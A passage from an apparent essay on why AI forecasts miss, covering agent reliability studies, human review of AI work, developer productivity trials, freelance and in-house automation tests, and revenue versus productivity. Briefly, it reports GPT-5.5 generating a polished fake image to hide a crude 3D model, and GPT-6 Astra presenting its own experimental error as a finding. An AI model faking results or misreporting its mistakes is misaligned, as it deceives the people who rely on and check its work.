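Researchers have begun to measure the reliability of office agents in a similar way. Rabanser, Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files. They also did 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions,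 changed data formats and made some tools fail.

The consistency score is the average of (2q − 1)² over all tasks, where q is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores.

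Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only a little in 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

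Other aspects of reliability improved faster. Newer models were better calibrated, so when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. They also broke the airline's rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. They became better at telling success from failure in their own customer service work, but not on GAIA. This matters because an agent that can detect a likely failure can request help, as a Waymo does.

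Consistency therefore improved more slowly than average accuracy, at least on these two benchmarks and with the one set of supporting software the researchers used for each. But their measure can make progress look worse than it is. A model that always fails at a task is perfectly consistent and scores 1. If its successor succeeds four times out of five, the score falls to 0.36, although the new model is far more useful.

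High accuracy also puts a minimum on consistency. If average accuracy a is above one half, the consistency score can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Consistency may therefore lag for years while a model goes from poor to good, then catch up as its accuracy approaches 100%. A forecaster who assumes that the past two years' slow improvement will continue could predict reliable agents too late.

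### When a person checks the work

Many uses of AI don't need high reliability because a person checks the result. Suppose a job takes a person T minutes and checking an agent's version takes c minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the job again whenever it fails, the average time needed is

c + (1 − p) × T

The average time is less than T whenever p is greater than c/T. For an hour-long job that takes ten minutes to check, an agent saves time if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. At a 60% success rate, the average falls from 60 minutes to 34. If checking takes 50 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 83% of the time to save any time.

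OpenAI's agents complete roughly 46% of three-hour research tasks. By this rule, an agent with that success rate saves time if a researcher can check each result in less than 83 minutes. It would be useless to someone who needed the work done without supervision. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the agent and assumes the researcher catches every mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability because people review their output. Programmers can read and test the code before using it, and discard bad attempts. AI tools for radiology also reached hospitals while radiologists still made the final diagnosis. Driver assistance was in use long before driverless taxis for much the same reason, although a driver may have only a second or two to correct a mistake, while a programmer can take an hour.

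Checking often fails in practice. Pan and colleagues describe a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained an invented court quotation and references to nonexistent works. Someone could have checked these in minutes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of checking AI's answers, was the most common concern about AI.

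Companies and governments also sometimes deploy systems that are not reliable enough, with no one checking their output. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The required level of reliability is therefore partly a decision about who will bear the consequences of mistakes. Forecasters can't work it out from a curve such as METR's, and an organisation that underestimates those consequences may deploy AI earlier than forecasters expect.

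The need for reliability fits the forecasts about driverless taxis and office agents well, since both forecasts were too early and mistakes by either technology can be serious. It also fits the failed prediction that hallucinations would be eliminated. It explains the laundry forecast much less well. A badly folded shirt is harmless and easy to notice, but robots were still too slow and clumsy to match a shop worker. The Angry Birds forecast is even harder to explain this way, because a program can lose any number of practice games without harm.

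## Test scores against real-world effects: what really divides the two sides?

Explanations based on difficulty, uneven ability and reliability all attribute forecasting errors to what AI can and can't do. Another view is that forecasters have judged AI's abilities fairly well but misjudged their consequences. If so, the divide is between test scores and practical effects, not between kinds of ability. AI could then score as well on tests as optimists expect while changing work as slowly as sceptics expect.

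The best-known version of this view is Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming impressive on the schedule one group predicted and useful on the schedule the other predicted. The remark is apt because people can agree about test scores and still disagree about the future. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects advanced AI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards such a system. Patel has blamed the gap between impressive and useful on models' inability to learn on the job as an employee does.

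Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the people who use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, ordinary technologies that nonetheless changed the world. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine.

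In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If AI discovers drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find better ways to test drugs. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results.

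Slow organisations and weak performance on open-ended tasks are different explanations for the gap between test scores and real-world effects. If hospitals are slow to change, an AI might be able to do a job for years before any hospital used it. If AI is bad at the open-ended parts of the job, reorganising the hospital won't help.

A gap between test scores and real-world effects does not by itself show a forecasting error, since someone who predicted high scores and slow effects would have been right about both. Showing that people expect too much of AI in practice requires comparing forecasts of its effects, recorded in advance, with the measured effects.

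### Developers with and without AI

METR collected forecasts of this kind for a trial in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on the trial's large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task, so any difference in average time should reflect the AI rather than the choice of tasks. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

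| Source | Effect of AI on the time needed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would take two hours without AI would take 73 minutes with it according to the economists' forecast, and 143 minutes according to the measured result. The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. AI may therefore have slowed the developers only slightly, but a saving anywhere near the forecasts is very unlikely.

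This is the best evidence for the view that people expect too much of AI in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, yet it did not make these developers faster. The economists and machine-learning experts were not promoting a product, so that doesn't explain their error.

Part of the reason may be that the developers already knew their projects very well, and that the projects had unwritten standards a model could not easily learn. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading the ones they rejected. A programmer starting on an unfamiliar project might have gained much more. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, so surveys that ask people how much AI helps them may be unreliable.

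METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models probably speed developers up materially. In the raw data, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no change.

The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and not affect the other six. AI would cut the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. But if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial to be sure of using AI on them, the trial will show no saving.

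Some developers had also started running several agents at once. If three tasks each take 70 minutes instead of 60 but run at the same time, timing each task separately shows a slowdown, even though the developer finishes all three much sooner. METR now considers this type of trial unreliable and is looking for other methods.

The economists and machine-learning experts were therefore clearly wrong about the tools of early 2025, but their forecasts may turn out to have been only a year or two early. A saving of 38% is at the edge of the follow-up's confidence interval for the original developers, and the selection problem makes the measured gain smaller than the real one.

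### Code that passes the tests

One reason for the gap is that a benchmark usually checks only part of what an employer wants. SWE-bench runs automated tests on an AI's solutions to real problems from open-source projects. Before accepting a change, a project's maintainers also consider whether the code is clear, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working.

In March 2026 METR reported a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

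If the same proportion applied to the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025, 80.9%, the top-scoring model would have produced acceptable code for only about 40% of the problems. This figure is rough because that model may have written better code than the average one in the study. The comparison is also a little unfair to AI, because a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and try again.

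Even so, anyone who treated the benchmark score as the share of programming work AI could do would have been wrong by about a factor of two.

### Whole projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects instead of single problems. It has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results:

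| Agent | Share of projects a client would accept |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index came out in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score of 15.8% is equivalent to 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for the best agent at the start. Better software around the models accounts for some of the rise. The newer agents worked with a second AI that criticised their output and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Companies have since released newer models, so its score probably understates what the best agents could do in December.

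OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI with professionals on realistic work. It covers 44 occupations, and experts judge the work without knowing which came from AI. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. But on the Remote Labor Index, the same model produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

The main reason is probably that the tests contain different kinds of tasks. GDPval tasks come with the files the model needs and mostly involve producing documents, slides or spreadsheets. Many freelance projects require a 3D model or an edited video, which means using professional software and checking the result by eye. A forecast of when AI would do "half of real office work as well as a professional" could be years too early by one measure and too late by the other.

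Some critics think GDPval covers the wrong kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI affects some fields much more than others. Their test has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, where the most expensive models are likely to matter most. This makes sense for tracking the best models, but a test that leaves out fields where AI isn't worth its price will make AI look more useful to the whole economy than it is.

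Automated grading can also make the gap between tests and real work look smaller. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Noticing this requires opening the 3D file, and AI is still poor at using such software. The judge still ranked the models in almost the right order, so it was much better at comparing models than at measuring how good each one was.

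How long a project took a professional did not predict whether AI could do it. Success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects, so METR's method of summarising ability by task length doesn't work here. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music.

### Epoch AI's own work

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI tested in October 2026 whether AI could do its employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models' work had to meet the same standards as an employee's, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

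The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. It also warns that the score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements first.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than a mistake in the experiment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but still drew a cluttered graphic where a human designer drew a simple one.

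The results improved in November, though not for every company. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference in the quality of work that is not reflected in Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, where the two models are roughly level at the top.

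A pass mark of 100% can also make progress look slower than it is. If a model's score on a task rises from 65% to 95%, Epoch AI still needs a person to correct the result, so the number of tasks it can hand over doesn't change. A further rise of a few points might then suddenly let Epoch AI automate the task. This has happened once already, with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually gets them right at the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues dropped them from the test because Epoch AI now partly automates them.

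Another favourable verdict on Fable 5.2 is compatible with these results. Ethan Mollick, the professor who writes the blog One Useful Thing, calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that this definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

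Slow organisations did not cause the low scores on the freelance projects and at Epoch AI, because nobody had to change a workflow or get a permit before the AI could succeed. The scores show that AI was still worse at whole pieces of work than its results on short, well-defined problems suggested, which supports the explanation based on open-ended tasks. They are also test results, so the useful distinction may be between narrow and broad tests.

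### Ability, use, revenue and productivity

AI's "real-world effects" can mean how many people use it, how much they pay for it, or how much more they produce with it. These can change at different rates, and forecasters can predict one too early and another too late.

| Quantity | What it measures | How forecasts have done |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What a system can do in a test | Too low for mathematics in 2022, slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
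| Use | How many people use it, and how often | Too early for driverless taxis and office agents |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Much too low for 2025 |
| Productivity | How much people produce per hour | Too high for experienced developers in early 2025; too soon to tell for the whole economy |

Revenue is the strongest evidence against the view that AI is less useful than people expect. The AI Digest survey's respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else, as Epoch AI notes, yet the three companies earned nearly twice what the respondents forecast. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that models are becoming useful faster than either group in Patel's comparison predicted.

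The same respondents thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, partly because many doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training. GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard. Forecasters thus overestimated how much AI would help experienced programmers but underestimated how much it would help novices in biology.

People have also taken up AI quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than use, so strong revenue growth is stronger evidence of demand than it would be at constant prices.

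But high revenue doesn't mean AI is useful for most work. A few groups of customers, such as software companies, may account for much of it. Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its cost for many tasks, and expect AI's impact to become even more uneven. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI would do little for the typical office and still badly underestimate what programmers would pay for it. Customers may also buy AI because they expect it to help later, or because their competitors have it.

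Productivity figures show no clear effect of AI so far. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is about the average rate since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range over the past two years.

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years learning to use computers. Hong and colleagues describe a similar "productivity paradox" in the contrast between AI's benchmark scores and its economic impact.

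Forecasts of AI revenue could be far too low while productivity barely moved, largely because that revenue is small relative to the economy. Even if all the three companies' customers were American, their annualized revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 would be only about 0.1% of the US economy. If customers got three times as much value as they paid for, the benefit would still be about 0.3%, which is easy to miss in figures that vary by more than that from one quarter to the next.

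Economists' productivity forecasts also differ widely, and one year's growth can't show which is right. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs had predicted a year earlier that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in US output per hour for ten years. The current figures look closer to Acemoglu's forecast, but Goldman Sachs's forecast covers the ten years after most companies adopt AI, and that period may have hardly begun.

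### Five possible dividing lines

The view that tests and effects divide the errors has at least four rivals. Each predicts that forecasters will expect too little of AI on one side of a line and too much on the other:

- **Test or effect:** too little on tests, too much for practical effects.
- **Digital or physical:** too little for software, too much for machines that move.
- **Checkable or open-ended:** too little where a computer can quickly check the answer, too much elsewhere.
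- **Error-tolerant or not:** too little where occasional mistakes are acceptable, too much where they aren't.
- **Neutral or interested forecaster:** too little from people with nothing to sell, too much from people promoting a product.

The table applies each line to eight forecasts from earlier sections. "Right" means that the line gives the correct direction of the error.

| Forecast | Actual error | Test or effect | Digital or physical | Checkable | Error-tolerant | Neutral forecaster |
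|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH in 2022 | Too low | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Go | Too late | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Slightly too high | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Adversarial robustness in 2022 | Slightly too high | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Robotaxis | Too early | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
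| Laundry folding | Too early | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| End of hallucinations | Too early | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| AI revenue in 2025 | Too low | Wrong | Right | Unclear | Right | Right |
| **Number right** | | **3** | **5** | **5** | **6** | **5** |

Several of these entries are debatable. The table lists the laundry question as a test because it was about technical feasibility, not how many robots people would buy. It also lists hallucination as a test because hallucination is a model property that benchmarks measure. If both were counted as real-world effects, the distinction between tests and effects would fit five entries instead of three, but it would still not fit revenue, the one clear measure of demand.

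Adversarial robustness counts as intolerant of mistakes because an attacker needs only one change to the input that fools the model. Revenue is hard to classify as checkable or not because it isn't a task. Much of it comes from coding, where a computer can run tests, but customers also pay for advice and help writing letters.

Error tolerance gets the most forecasts right and the fewest wrong. Checkability also gets only two clearly wrong, and it would tie with error tolerance if revenue counted as mostly checkable. Neither result is strong evidence. Five of the eight forecasts overestimated AI, so always predicting an overestimate would get five right, the same score as three of the dividing lines. Sorting the forecasts by coin toss would get at least six right about 14% of the time. With five independent sets of coin tosses, the chance that at least one gets six or more right is about 54%.

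The result also depends on how much weight small forecasting errors get. Without SWE-bench Verified and adversarial robustness, where the errors were small, six cases remain. Checkability has no clear failures among them, while error tolerance, the digital line and the forecaster's motives have one each, so these cases barely distinguish the four explanations.

Adding two cases from outside the table changes the ranking of the dividing lines again. None of the lines explains Angry Birds, which is digital, easy to score and tolerant of mistakes, and which neutral researchers expected too soon. The developer trial fits the line between tests and effects better than it fits most of the others. It also fits checkability if the maintainers' standards count as open-ended. It contradicts error tolerance, because the developers could review the AI's code and discard anything bad. Error tolerance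 now sorts six of the ten cases correctly, and checkability sorts six of the nine it can classify.

The distinction between digital and physical tasks may also become less useful as robots improve. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November, after rising from 17% to 25% in the year before. General-purpose language models now rank first and second in the company's index, ahead of systems designed only to control robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, and it acknowledges that robots are still slow and can't yet do most of the real-world tasks in its tests. But if the models that write software also prove best at controlling robots, forecasters who expect robotics to lag by decades could be the next to predict progress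 far too late.

Error tolerance and checkability separate the two sides better than the other dividing lines do, partly because they overlap. A mistake in a program does little harm if a test catches it before anyone uses the program, so easy checking makes errors more tolerable. Driving has neither advantage. The two properties differ for laundry, where mistakes are tolerable but practice is difficult for a robot.
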